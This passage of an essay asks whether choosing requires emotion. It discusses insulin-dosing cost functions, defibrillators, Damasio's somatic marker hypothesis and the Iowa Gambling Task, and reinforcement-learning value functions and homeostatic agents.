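The target range in the formula is a value judgement, as the weight is. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) uses a range of 70 to 140. With that upper limit, dose B puts glucose 60 above the range and gets a penalty of 3,600, so even a weight of 10 would favour dose A.

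Designers generally give low blood glucose more weight than high because lows do immediate harm, which is usually worse than the harm from a temporary high, as *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning* (2021) explains. In a simulation reported in *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017), equal weights led to some minor lows. Giving deviations below the target twice the weight of those above it eliminated them.

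Some weights are far more lopsided. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) describes a controller with a weight of 1,000,000 for glucose below about 81 mg/dL, 50 for glucose above 180 and 1 for distance from a target of 108. The controller penalizes a reading of 63 about 13,000 times as heavily as a reading of 198, although each is 18 outside the limits. A high would have to reach roughly 2,700 mg/dL to receive the same penalty as that low. In practice, this nearly rules out any dose for which the controller forecasts a low, much as MYCIN's fixed order of drug combinations put some options ahead of others whatever the details.

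Designers also add separate limits in case the forecast is wrong. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes a controller that scores possible doses using many simulated outcomes and penalises large changes from the last dose for the same meal. It then caps the dose according to how much earlier insulin is still active in the body. Control-IQ, a commercial system, has a dedicated safety module for preventing low blood glucose, according to UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology*.

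### Dosing without meal announcements

Most automated pumps still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal, and often to confirm a dose, because insulin acts too slowly to catch up easily once glucose has started rising. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, tested what happens when people stop announcing meals in this way. In their trial, CLOSE IT, adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source system and announced meals for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 of them to stop and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks.

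By the end, the group that had stopped spent 66% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the group that continued spent 69%. After adjusting for each group's earlier results, the group that had stopped did 2.2 percentage points worse, or about half an hour a day, with an uncertainty range from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. The conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports no significant difference in time spent with low glucose.

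The researchers had decided to accept a loss of up to 7 percentage points, or about 1 hour 40 minutes a day. That margin is also a value weight, because it sets how much glucose control is worth giving up to avoid carbohydrate counting. Patients might accept a larger loss, or none, depending on how exhausting they find the counting.

CLOSE IT was small, and all its participants had already spent 12 weeks learning the system. It tested automatic dosing as a whole, so it isn't evidence for any particular cost function. It also didn't remove people entirely. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note in *Fully closed-loop systems* that users of such systems may still have to report exercise or other sudden changes in their insulin needs and deal with equipment failures. Researchers disagree about whether these systems should be called "fully closed-loop", and Isaacs (2026) discusses a new consensus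 in *Diabetes Dialogue* on what a system must achieve to qualify.

When Lal and colleagues wrote their review, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements. Companies are also testing such systems in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin. The pump maker Insulet is enrolling up to 350 adults in a trial and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* summarises an earlier trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their blood glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the system and 38% with conventional treatment. One participant had an episode of severely low blood glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.

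Patients have unequal control over the settings. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, and Lal and colleagues criticise their "one-size-fits-all" design for leaving little room for adjustment. The open-source algorithm in CLOSE IT has more adjustable settings than any other, but few specialists know enough to tune all of them well. A patient who lives alone and dreads low blood sugar at night might want the algorithm to give more weight to avoiding lows than the manufacturer chose, but may be unable to find out how much weight it gives them.

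### Do these devices choose anything?

The objection that people made all the choices when they set up these devices has some force for the defibrillator but is weaker for the insulin controller. A doctor who programs a cut-off of 200 beats per minute has chosen to treat rhythms faster than that, and the defibrillator, whose rules would fit on a page, carries out the instruction later. Nobody at the company that made the insulin controller considered whether a particular woman should get 0.4 units at ten past three on a Tuesday morning. The company chose a way of comparing doses, and the controller applied it to a forecast that didn't exist until then.

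Both devices select an option and carry it out, which is all the task requires. They apply someone else's ranking, but so does a nurse who adjusts a drip according to a hospital protocol, and it would be odd to say that she makes no decisions. The sceptic's view that real choosing requires values of one's own is more convincing about responsibility. If a badly set cut-off leads to needless shocks, the defibrillator can't be held responsible, and the patient would reasonably complain to the doctor or the manufacturer.

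These devices are therefore evidence against the claim that choosing requires emotion, at least in its most general form. The insulin controller minimises a number that marks some doses as bad. A defender of the claim might call this emotion-like, but then any program that minimises a number would qualify, and the claim would mean only that a machine needs a ranking. The defibrillator is a clearer counterexample because it doesn't need to score its options. It compares a heart rate with a cut-off, and nothing about its own condition, such as a low battery, makes it less likely to choose a shock.

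### Why fixed weights work here

Neither device has many options. A defibrillator can wait, pace or shock, and an insulin controller only sets the insulin dose. Their designers could think through nearly everything the devices might do, which would be impossible for a system that planned all of a patient's care.

Both devices also get feedback quickly. A controller that gives slightly too little insulin can give more after the next reading. It can't remove insulin it has already given, which is another reason to be more careful about low blood sugar than high. A defibrillator can detect within seconds whether a shock has ended the arrhythmia and deliver another if it hasn't.

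However, this kind of feedback corrects the treatment, not the weights. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that stopping an arrhythmia doesn't prove the patient would otherwise have died. A defibrillator with its cut-off set too low could stop every rhythm it treated and seem to have a perfect record. Researchers had to compare groups of patients to discover that the usual settings were too aggressive.

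Finally, people largely agree about the harms. Nearly everyone with a defibrillator wants to survive a cardiac arrest and avoid needless shocks, whereas the couple considering prostate surgery disagreed about which outcome was worse. It can be enough to agree on which harm is worse without agreeing on how much worse. Insulin researchers have given low blood sugar relative weights from 2 to 20,000, all of which make the controller more cautious about it.

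A patient who agreed to a device's treatment may change their mind while the device is still working. Someone dying of cancer, for example, may no longer want a shock that would prolong their life by a few days, but their defibrillator will still deliver it unless a clinician has turned that function off.

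## Brain-injured patients who reason well and choose badly

Defibrillators and insulin pumps choose without emotion, but they choose among few options, using values that people set in advance. The evidence that choosing requires emotion comes mainly from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Unlike the devices, these people have to make the decisions of ordinary life for themselves. The best known of them is Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*.

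### Elliot

Elliot had a tumour surgically removed, and his brain was damaged during the treatment. According to Edge's essay *Caring Machines*, he kept his long-term memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning. But he struggled to decide what to have for lunch, when to see a doctor or which colour pen to use in his calendar.

Most writers take Elliot to be the patient called EVR in a 1985 case report by Paul Eslinger and Damasio. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of studies of such damage, quotes the report at length. EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He went through the seating plans, the menus and the management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. Yet he also put all his savings into a house-building business with a man his old company had fired, though his family and friends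 warned him against it. The business failed and he went bankrupt.

These look like opposite failures, since EVR couldn't make a choice when almost nothing depended on it but made one far too easily when his savings were at stake.

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes other patients with similar damage. They had been successful before their injury, but afterwards they chose unsuitable friends, partners and activities, often losing money and their standing with other people. Their IQ scores, language, attention and working memory stayed normal, and they could still answer questions about how to behave in social situations. But they showed and felt less emotion than before in situations where most people would react. Damasio concluded that this loss of emotion was part of the reason they chose badly.

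### How a somatic marker would work

Damasio's explanation is that people learn to associate kinds of situation with the emotions they felt in them, and that these associations steer later choices. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming colleague who never paid it back. Years later, another charming colleague offers her a share in his business. She thinks about what she could do and what might follow. Her ventromedial cortex stores the link between such situations and the earlier emotion, and at almost the same moment it triggers that emotion again through other parts of the brain, such as the amygdala. Her stomach tightens, and her brain registers the change while she is picturing herself as a partner. This bodily signal, which Damasio calls a somatic marker, marks that picture as bad.

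In what Damasio calls the "as if" body loop, the brain areas that normally register the body's state act as if the body had changed, without any change in the stomach or the skin. He suspected that people use this shortcut more often than the full loop. A conscious marker acts as an alarm or an incentive, but a marker can also bias attention and reasoning without the person noticing it. Damasio thought many everyday decisions involve no feeling at all.

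In this theory, markers narrow the options, and reasoning then compares the rest. Someone comparing 20 restaurants on five features has 100 judgements to make, but if markers rule out 17 restaurants at once, only 15 judgements are left. Without markers, Damasio wrote, the options become "virtually equalized" and the person must work through them all by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out past experience. This fits EVR's evenings in the car. Damasio added that random and impulsive choices are a related pattern, which would fit the business partnership. However, a theory that allows for both endless deliberation and recklessness is hard to test on case histories.

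Damasio's group therefore looked for the missing signals in the laboratory. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and so roughly indicates emotional arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises. Damasio expected this because he thought such simple stimuli take a different route through the brain. But these patients didn't respond to pictures of mutilated bodies and scenes of social catastrophe, as healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did.

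### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a card game that was meant to reproduce the patients' difficulties in real life. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one card at a time, with the aim of making as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a fine. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs card by card. For each ten cards, they come to this:

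| Deck | Pay per card | Fines in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks, A and B, pay twice as much per card as the good ones. The fine in deck B doesn't come until the ninth card, so a player who began with that deck would be $800 up after eight cards and $350 down after nine.

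The 1994 experiment compared 44 healthy people with six patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, drifted towards C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept playing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Damasio thought the healthy players must have sensed which decks were risky, because they couldn't have calculated it. When his group had healthy people with unusually good memories think aloud while playing, none could give the net result for each deck.

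In a follow-up published in 1997, the researchers also measured players' skin conductance and interrupted the game to ask them about it. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises the results. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks from around the 50th card and could explain the game from around the 80th. But well before the hunch, they had begun to prefer the good decks, and their skin conductance had begun to rise in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad one. Some healthy players chose well without ever working out how the game was set up.

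The patients' skin responded normally after they won or lost money, but not beforehand. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This is the most important result for the claim that choosing requires emotion, though it comes from a handful of people. These patients had roughly the knowledge that Lindley's procedure for maximising expected utility needs, and they said they wanted to win, or had at least agreed to try, so something had gone wrong between knowing and choosing.

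### What healthy players know

The claim that people choose well before they know why depends on finding out what they know, and the 1997 study asked only two broad questions, about what was going on in the game and how the player felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, thought that players might keep quiet about tentative ideas if the questions were so open. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. For each deck, students estimated the usual win, the number of losses in ten cards and the size of an average loss. Maia and McClelland could then work out the result that a student ought to expect from a card:

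expected result = usual win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

For example, a student who thinks that deck B pays $100 a card, with one loss of about $1,000 in every ten cards, should expect to break even. If the same student thinks that deck D pays $50 a card, with one loss of $200 in every ten, the student should expect to gain $30 a card from D and knows enough to prefer it.

By the first round of questions, most students already knew enough to pick one of the two decks that had done best for them so far. Maia and McClelland judged each student by the cards that student had drawn, because the bad decks are ahead early in the game. Nearly all the students who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Another 20 students who answered only the original questions produced much the same results as in 1997, which suggests that the new questions explained the different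 findings. Maia and McClelland pointed out that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal helps a person choose, whatever the person knows. They argued that if knowledge alone caused the skin responses, the patients who understood the game would have had them too.

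This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up what made the experiment striking. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, still describes the hypothesis as saying that emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge, so in that version the timing matters a good deal. Maia and McClelland also found that their students knew the better decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were exploring or enjoyed the risk. Bechara and colleagues took this as more evidence that knowledge isn't enough to choose well. But the students presumably had normal emotions, so a gap between knowing and choosing doesn't by itself show that emotion is missing.

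### Whether the patients can change their minds

A simpler possible explanation of the patients' losses is that they can learn which decks are good but can't reverse what they have learned. Decks A and B start well, so every player learns to like them and then has to unlearn that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

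Bechara and colleagues had several answers to the reversal explanation. Many of these patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. They also leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but go back to it sooner and more often. One analysis suggested that their choices depended more on the most recent card than on the whole run of cards. Bechara and colleagues also argued that even if the patients do have trouble with reversal, giving up a habit needs a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker.

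Counting any signal that stops a habit as a somatic marker is too convenient, because a failure of reversal could then never count against the hypothesis. Better evidence comes from a version of the game that Damasio describes, in which the penalties came first and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients still chose badly, so attraction to an early reward can't fully explain their choices.

Later research has been more favorable to the reversal account. Messimeris and colleagues report that these patients usually learn normally when each option always brings the same reward, but in most studies they have trouble when the rewards change. In one experiment, participants learned to link certain images with certain foods and then ate one of the foods until they were full. The patients kept choosing the images linked to the food they no longer wanted. The reviewers also warn that people with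 damage elsewhere in the brain can do badly on the Iowa task, partly because it combines so many difficulties. Bechara and colleagues had already agreed with this point, since poor working memory alone would make the task hard.

### Whether the body steers the choice

If somatic markers guide decisions in general, bodily signals should predict choices in other games too. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes three studies in which Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow tested this with an on-screen balloon. Each pump earned points that could become cash, but players lost the points if the balloon burst before they banked them. Players sweated more after a burst, as the hypothesis predicts, but how much they sweated before a decision was unrelated to whether they pumped or banked.

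A supporter of Damasio could reply that the "as if" loop produces no skin response. But then a skin response can support the theory, while its absence can't refute it. The balloon studies tested only healthy people, so they don't explain why the patients choose badly.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, goes further and rejects any important role for bodily feedback. It quotes Damasio's description of a squirrel that sees a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran", and objects to the idea that the signal has to travel through the body before the animal can act. The "as if" loop again avoids the objection, but it makes the body optional, which reduces a somatic marker to a signal inside the brain that marks an option as good or bad.

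*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 summary of the dispute, reports that defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis consider none of the criticisms fatal and say that brain imaging and drug studies also support it. The critics have done more damage to the proposed mechanism than to the observation behind it. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, call the hypothesis a "putative account" of how bodily tags guide decisions in typical people. That account could be wrong without casting doubt on the observation that EVR lost his savings.

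### Unstable preferences

If ventromedial damage destroyed a person's ability to rank options, their choices should contradict one another. They might choose an apple over a banana, the banana over a cherry, and then the cherry over the apple. Earlier studies had found more of these cycles in patients than in healthy people. But a person who makes such a cycle may have no ranking, or may have one that shifts a little between choices.

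Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found a way to tell these apart. They tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles, and the researchers had picked options that were close in value. Each pair from a set of five came up 15 times. If someone always chooses from some ranking, even one that changes, then the probabilities for any three options must satisfy

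P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If someone's preferences don't go in circles, and they pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 40% of the time. Someone whose preferences do go in circles might pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 10% of the time, when the rule requires at least 80%. The test is hard to pass by luck, because only about 5% of all possible sets of percentages for five options satisfy every condition.

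None of the 39 tests on the ventromedial patients found a significant violation, compared with five of the 60 tests on healthy people. The patients still had more cycles than healthy people when they chose between pairs they saw only once (9.9% of choices compared with 5.7%), and a model of their choices and response times suggested that their judgements of value were noisier. So the patients had rankings and used them, but their rankings were less stable than those of healthy people.

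*The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* reports a similar result for choices between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Under standard conditions, patients were no more inconsistent than healthy people, averaging 0.75 inconsistent preferences compared with 0.94. They were more inconsistent in a condition that involved imagining future events, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.61.

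The patients in the 2022 study weren't paralysed by indecision either. When they chose against their usual ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for healthy people. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that such patients "can still make decisions readily", which is hard to reconcile with EVR's hours of driving between restaurants. The injuries may explain part of the difference, since most patients in these studies have damage on only one side of the brain, and the intact side may compensate. Choosing between chocolate bars on a laptop is also much easier than choosing a business partner, because the options are already laid out and the choice has few consequences.

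Brain damage can change how patients rank their options, as well as make the ranking less steady. In moral dilemmas, these patients are more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several. Whether this is a bad choice depends on one's ethics, and a strict utilitarian would say the patients are right. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people, since emotions can mislead.

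### From patients to machines

*Caring Machines* concludes from Elliot's case that a machine that could think but not feel would solve problems without ever deciding anything. It argues that deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is fundamentally emotional. It adds that scientists are a long way from building a machine that has emotions. The essay compares an unfeeling machine to a severely depressed person who stays in bed for days because nothing seems likely to bring any pleasure, and predicts that the machine would "remain forever bedbound". On this view, people have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless the machines can also feel.

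The argument works only if "wanting" means the same thing in both of its premises. Deciding plausibly requires wanting if wanting only means ranking one outcome above another. Wanting is plausibly emotional if it means feeling drawn to something. The essay treats these as the same because no objective formula can show whether an apple is better than an orange, so people have to go by which they feel like eating. But a machine needs only some ranking of apples and oranges, not an objectively correct one, and the owner of the fruit can supply it.

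Three requirements for choosing are easy to confuse: a ranking of the options, a ranking that the chooser quickly learns from experience, and felt emotion.

Any choice that isn't random needs a ranking of some kind. The patients had rankings, as the tests with chocolate bars and artworks showed, and they used them. But their rankings were unsteady and slow to change when the rewards changed, which shows that having a ranking isn't enough to choose well.

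The evidence best supports the need for a ranking that the chooser learns from experience, at least when outcomes are uncertain and nobody has supplied a ranking in advance. The patients' trouble with reversal and the food experiment both support this. There is less evidence that markers save time. That idea comes from Damasio's theory and from cases like EVR's, but the patients in the laboratory weren't slow. Their rankings mainly failed to stay steady or keep up with events.

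A machine could, in principle, meet this requirement. A short program could play the Iowa task using only averages. Suppose it takes ten cards from each deck and averages −$25 a card for A and B and +$25 for C and D. It has broken even after those 40 cards, and if it splits the remaining 60 between C and D, it finishes $1,500 ahead. This is easier for a program than for Damasio's volunteers, who couldn't keep track of the totals. Choosing a business partner, as EVR did, is harder because nobody gets 100 turns at it. A machine in his position would have to learn from a few bad experiences with other people and apply the lesson to someone new, which simple averages can't do. Some researchers compare emotions with the value functions that learning programs use to generalise in this way.

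The case for felt emotion is much weaker. Damasio's theory allows markers to work unconsciously, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that a choice has to involve a feeling. The comparison with depression has a further problem, because Messimeris and colleagues found little evidence that patients with Elliot's kind of injury report less pleasure. One study found lower self-reported happiness, but a larger one of combat veterans found no greater loss of pleasure after damage to both sides of the area. In a gambling experiment, patients rated their winnings as pleasant in the normal way.

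Damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, deeper brain structures involved in motivation, would be a better human example for the essay. Messimeris and colleagues report that after such damage, people no longer try harder for a larger reward. This suggests that people need some motivating signal before they will make an effort, though it still doesn't show that the signal has to be felt.

Machines may not need even that, because they don't default to inactivity. A person who finds nothing attractive may stay in bed, but a program that scores all its options equally will typically carry out the first one on the list unless someone has written it to wait. An insulin pump keeps dosing through the night without wanting anything. If a machine resembled these patients, the more likely danger would be acting on a ranking that was out of date or badly matched to the situation, as EVR may have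 done when he handed over his savings.

The essay ends by advising anyone who builds a machine that can feel to make it care about other people's feelings too, like a dolphin rather than a shark. If a machine can act without feeling, this advice comes too late in the argument, because whoever gives such a machine its ranking would already need to make sure that other people's interests count in it.

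## Artificial agents with needs and emotion-like states

Elliot seemed to lack a signal that marked options as good or bad and updated as events changed. Programmers have built several versions of such a signal into machines. The signal counts as emotion-like evaluation if it changes which option the machine chooses, whether or not the machine feels anything.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed an early model of an agent with needs and emotion-like states in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had objected that human thinking, unlike any existing program, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) answered that a program can have many motives without emotion. A program that does one thing at a time can put its goals in a queue or give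 each a fixed share of its time. It can also judge every option by several criteria, as chess programs already did when they weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre.

Working through goals in a queue fails when one is urgent. If a pan catches fire while a man is doing his taxes, he has to put it out before he finishes them. Simon argued that a mind in an unpredictable world needs an interrupt system that can monitor for trouble while other work goes on and set that work aside for a new goal. He thought much of what people call emotion is this system at work.

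Sudden noises, anxious memories and bodily needs can all interrupt an ongoing activity. In Simon's example of hunger and thirst, each drive grows with the hours since the last meal or drink and interrupts when it passes a threshold. The drive with the smaller bodily reserve grows faster. Interruptions become rarer with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can do both. If the signal that caused an interruption persists, it can also interrupt the response to the emergency.

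Simon was writing about people, but Ventura (2009), in *Emotions*, counts Simon's paper among the few early arguments for emotion mechanisms in machines, along with Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher's 1981 paper "Why robots will have emotions". An interrupt would help an autonomous machine notice when a decision is due, as Fox and Krause require. But it is a simple mechanism to call emotion, since an ordinary computer interrupts its work whenever someone presses a key. It also settles only when to reconsider, so the man with the burning pan still has to choose between a lid and a fire extinguisher.

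### Learning what a situation is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers for how well things went. Its aim, as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* defines it, is to maximise the expected sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates this sum for a given situation or action.

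The program can learn the estimate from its own surprises. After each step it calculates a prediction error and uses it to correct the old value:

error = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

new estimate = old estimate + α × error

The learning rate α sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. Suppose a robot walks from a hall into a kitchen and finds a reward of 10. All its values start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. On the first trip, the kitchen's value rises to 5 and the hall's stays at zero. On the second, the robot enters a kitchen it already values at 5, so the hall's value rises to 2.5, and the kitchen's then rises to 7.5. After enough trips, both are close to 10. The robot can then prefer the kitchen door to the door of an empty room before it receives any reward on that trip.

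A good value function also works in situations the program has never encountered. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) describes a component of the game-playing program AlphaZero that estimates the chance of winning from any position. With this estimate, AlphaZero can judge a move without playing the game to the end.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI before starting the AI company SSI, has compared emotions to value functions. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he recalled reading about a brain-damaged man, much like Elliot, who took hours to choose his socks. Patel asked what the counterpart of emotion in machine learning would be. Sutskever replied that it "should be some kind of a value function thing", but added that there was no great analogy, because value functions didn't play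 a prominent role in current work.

Sutskever was thinking of how companies train language models to reason. A model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution before it gets a score, which is then used to train every step. With a value function, it could learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that they work in so many situations because they are simple. They can also mislead, as hunger does where food is abundant.

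His claim is weaker than the claim that choosing requires emotion. He said that anything that can be done with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly. He thought a more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. Still, slowness matters when there are few chances to learn, as with EVR's choice of business partner.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical commentary, objects to the use of the brain-damage case because the injury may have spared some emotion and may have harmed thinking as well as feeling. The laboratory results on similar patients give this objection some support, since those patients had trouble updating what they had learned, which is a fault in a value function but not necessarily a loss of feeling.

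### Rewards that depend on need

The robot in the kitchen gets a reward of 10 for food whether it is starving or full. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed making rewards depend on the body's state. Homeostasis is the process that keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose within safe limits. In their model, each variable has a set point, and "drive" measures how far the whole body is from its set points. The reward for an action is how much it reduces drive.

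In the simplest version, drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of energy and 2 units short of warmth. Eating reduces the energy shortage by 2, and sitting by a heater reduces the warmth shortage by 2.

| | Short of energy by 6, warmth by 2 | Short of energy by 2, warmth by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive now | 36 + 4 = 40 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| Reward for eating | 40 − (16 + 4) = 20 | 40 − (0 + 36) = 4 |
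| Reward for warming | 40 − (36 + 0) = 4 | 40 − (4 + 16) = 20 |

The hungry agent should eat and the cold one should warm up, though nobody has reset either agent's priorities. After two meals, the hungry agent is 2 units short of both its energy and warmth set points, so eating and warming up would earn the same reward. Once it reaches its energy set point, another meal would overshoot by 2 and earn a reward of −4.

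People still have to supply the rule for how the priorities change. They choose the set points and the units, which act as value weights. If they measured warmth in half-degrees instead of degrees, a shortage of 2 would become 4 and contribute 16 to the drive instead of 4. The insulin controllers described earlier similarly square the difference between a patient's glucose and its target.

Keramati and Gutkin prefer a version in which a strong need reduces the reward for meeting the others, because animals behave this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. One formula with this property adds up the fourth powers of the deviations and takes the square root. An agent 6 units short of energy then gets a reward of 20 for a meal if it is warm enough, but only about 5 if it is also 10 units short of warmth.

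They also proved that an agent maximising these rewards keeps its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. If D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later ones, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

for any course of action that ends at the set points. The starting drive is fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by making the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes. An agent that goes from a drive of 40 to 20 and then 0 would earn 40 in total, and so would one that goes from 40 to 100 and then 0, even if 100 is close to death. With γ at 0.9, the safer route earns 38 and the dangerous one 30.

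Because the agent learns values as well as sensing its needs, it can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents learned the same response, which a thermostat that reacted only to cold could not produce.

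Another simulation tested whether an agent could learn to avoid extreme states without first experiencing them. One agent started 30 units from its set point, moved one unit at a time, and never went more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the greatest distance any reached was 61 units. This is less reassuring for a machine in the real world, where a single step can lead to an extreme state, such as a fall down a staircase.

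The reward can also lead an agent to overeat. Keramati and Gutkin modeled this by adding a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. In the squared version, a bonus of 5 would turn the −4 for an unnecessary meal into +1, so the agent would eat it. The next meal would bring −7 even with the bonus, so the agent would stop, but above its set point. The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, which leaves out company and novelty.

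### Dividing time between activities

Gros's proposal covers activities that meet no bodily need. He argues that no agent, however powerful its computer, could calculate the best way to spend its whole life, because the world is too complex to forecast. In his view, people use emotions to decide what to do next and reasoning to do it well.

His example is a program that can play chess, play Go or join a chat room. After each game, it labels the experience as satisfying if it won, challenging if its chance of winning fell dangerously low, and boring if that chance stayed above, say, 70%. These labels don't depend on a particular game's rules, so the program could apply them to a new game. A designer gives the program a "character", which is the proportion of satisfying, challenging and boring experiences it should aim for. The program adjusts how often it picks each activity until its experiences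 match these proportions as closely as possible.

Suppose its record looks like this:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Go | 30% | 60% | 10% |

A program whose character is a target of 40% satisfying, 35% challenging and 25% boring games should split its time equally. One with targets of 34%, 50% and 16% should play Go four times out of five. A run of weak opponents might make half of the first program's recent games boring, twice its target. Gros suggests that the program could treat this gap as a drive and choose Go until its mix of games matches the target again.

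The paper explains how to build such a program but reports no test of one, and Gros writes that detailed ways of testing the idea still need to be developed. The program would vary its activities without a timetable, but its character is another set of value weights, and those weights apply to the agent's experiences rather than their results. A hospital wouldn't want a program that took a difficult case before an urgent one because it needed more challenge. Gros also allows for ordinary rewards, either alongside the emotional targets or as one of them, and someone would have to decide how much they count.

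### Measured benefits

*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to build emotion-like states into AI and rates how well developed each kind is. It rates only the production of text or speech in a requested emotional style as mature, and that has little to do with choosing.

The clearest reported gains are in memory. One program stores an emotional label with each memory and uses it when deciding what to keep. It scored 51.1% on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for a version without the labels. A language model that retrieved memories partly by emotional similarity identified full personality types with 50% accuracy on a benchmark, up from 37.5%. These results suggest that emotional labels help a program find relevant memories, at least where the task concerns emotion or personality, but they don't show that the program makes better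 decisions.

The evidence on action is thinner. Li and colleagues describe a robot that moves more cautiously as its battery runs down, but they rate this work as early. They also cite a robot whose emotional state significantly changed its speed and task completion time, but a change in speed isn't necessarily an improvement. In another study, people liked an assembly robot better when it apologised and showed emotion, though it took much longer to finish the job.

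Li and colleagues conclude that narrow tasks don't need emotional components, while a highly autonomous general system may need "a controlled internal drive and value-evaluation system". That sounds much like a value function combined with some needs. They rate such needs in machines as "absent", which is too harsh because the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio had already helped build a small example.

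### Having something at stake

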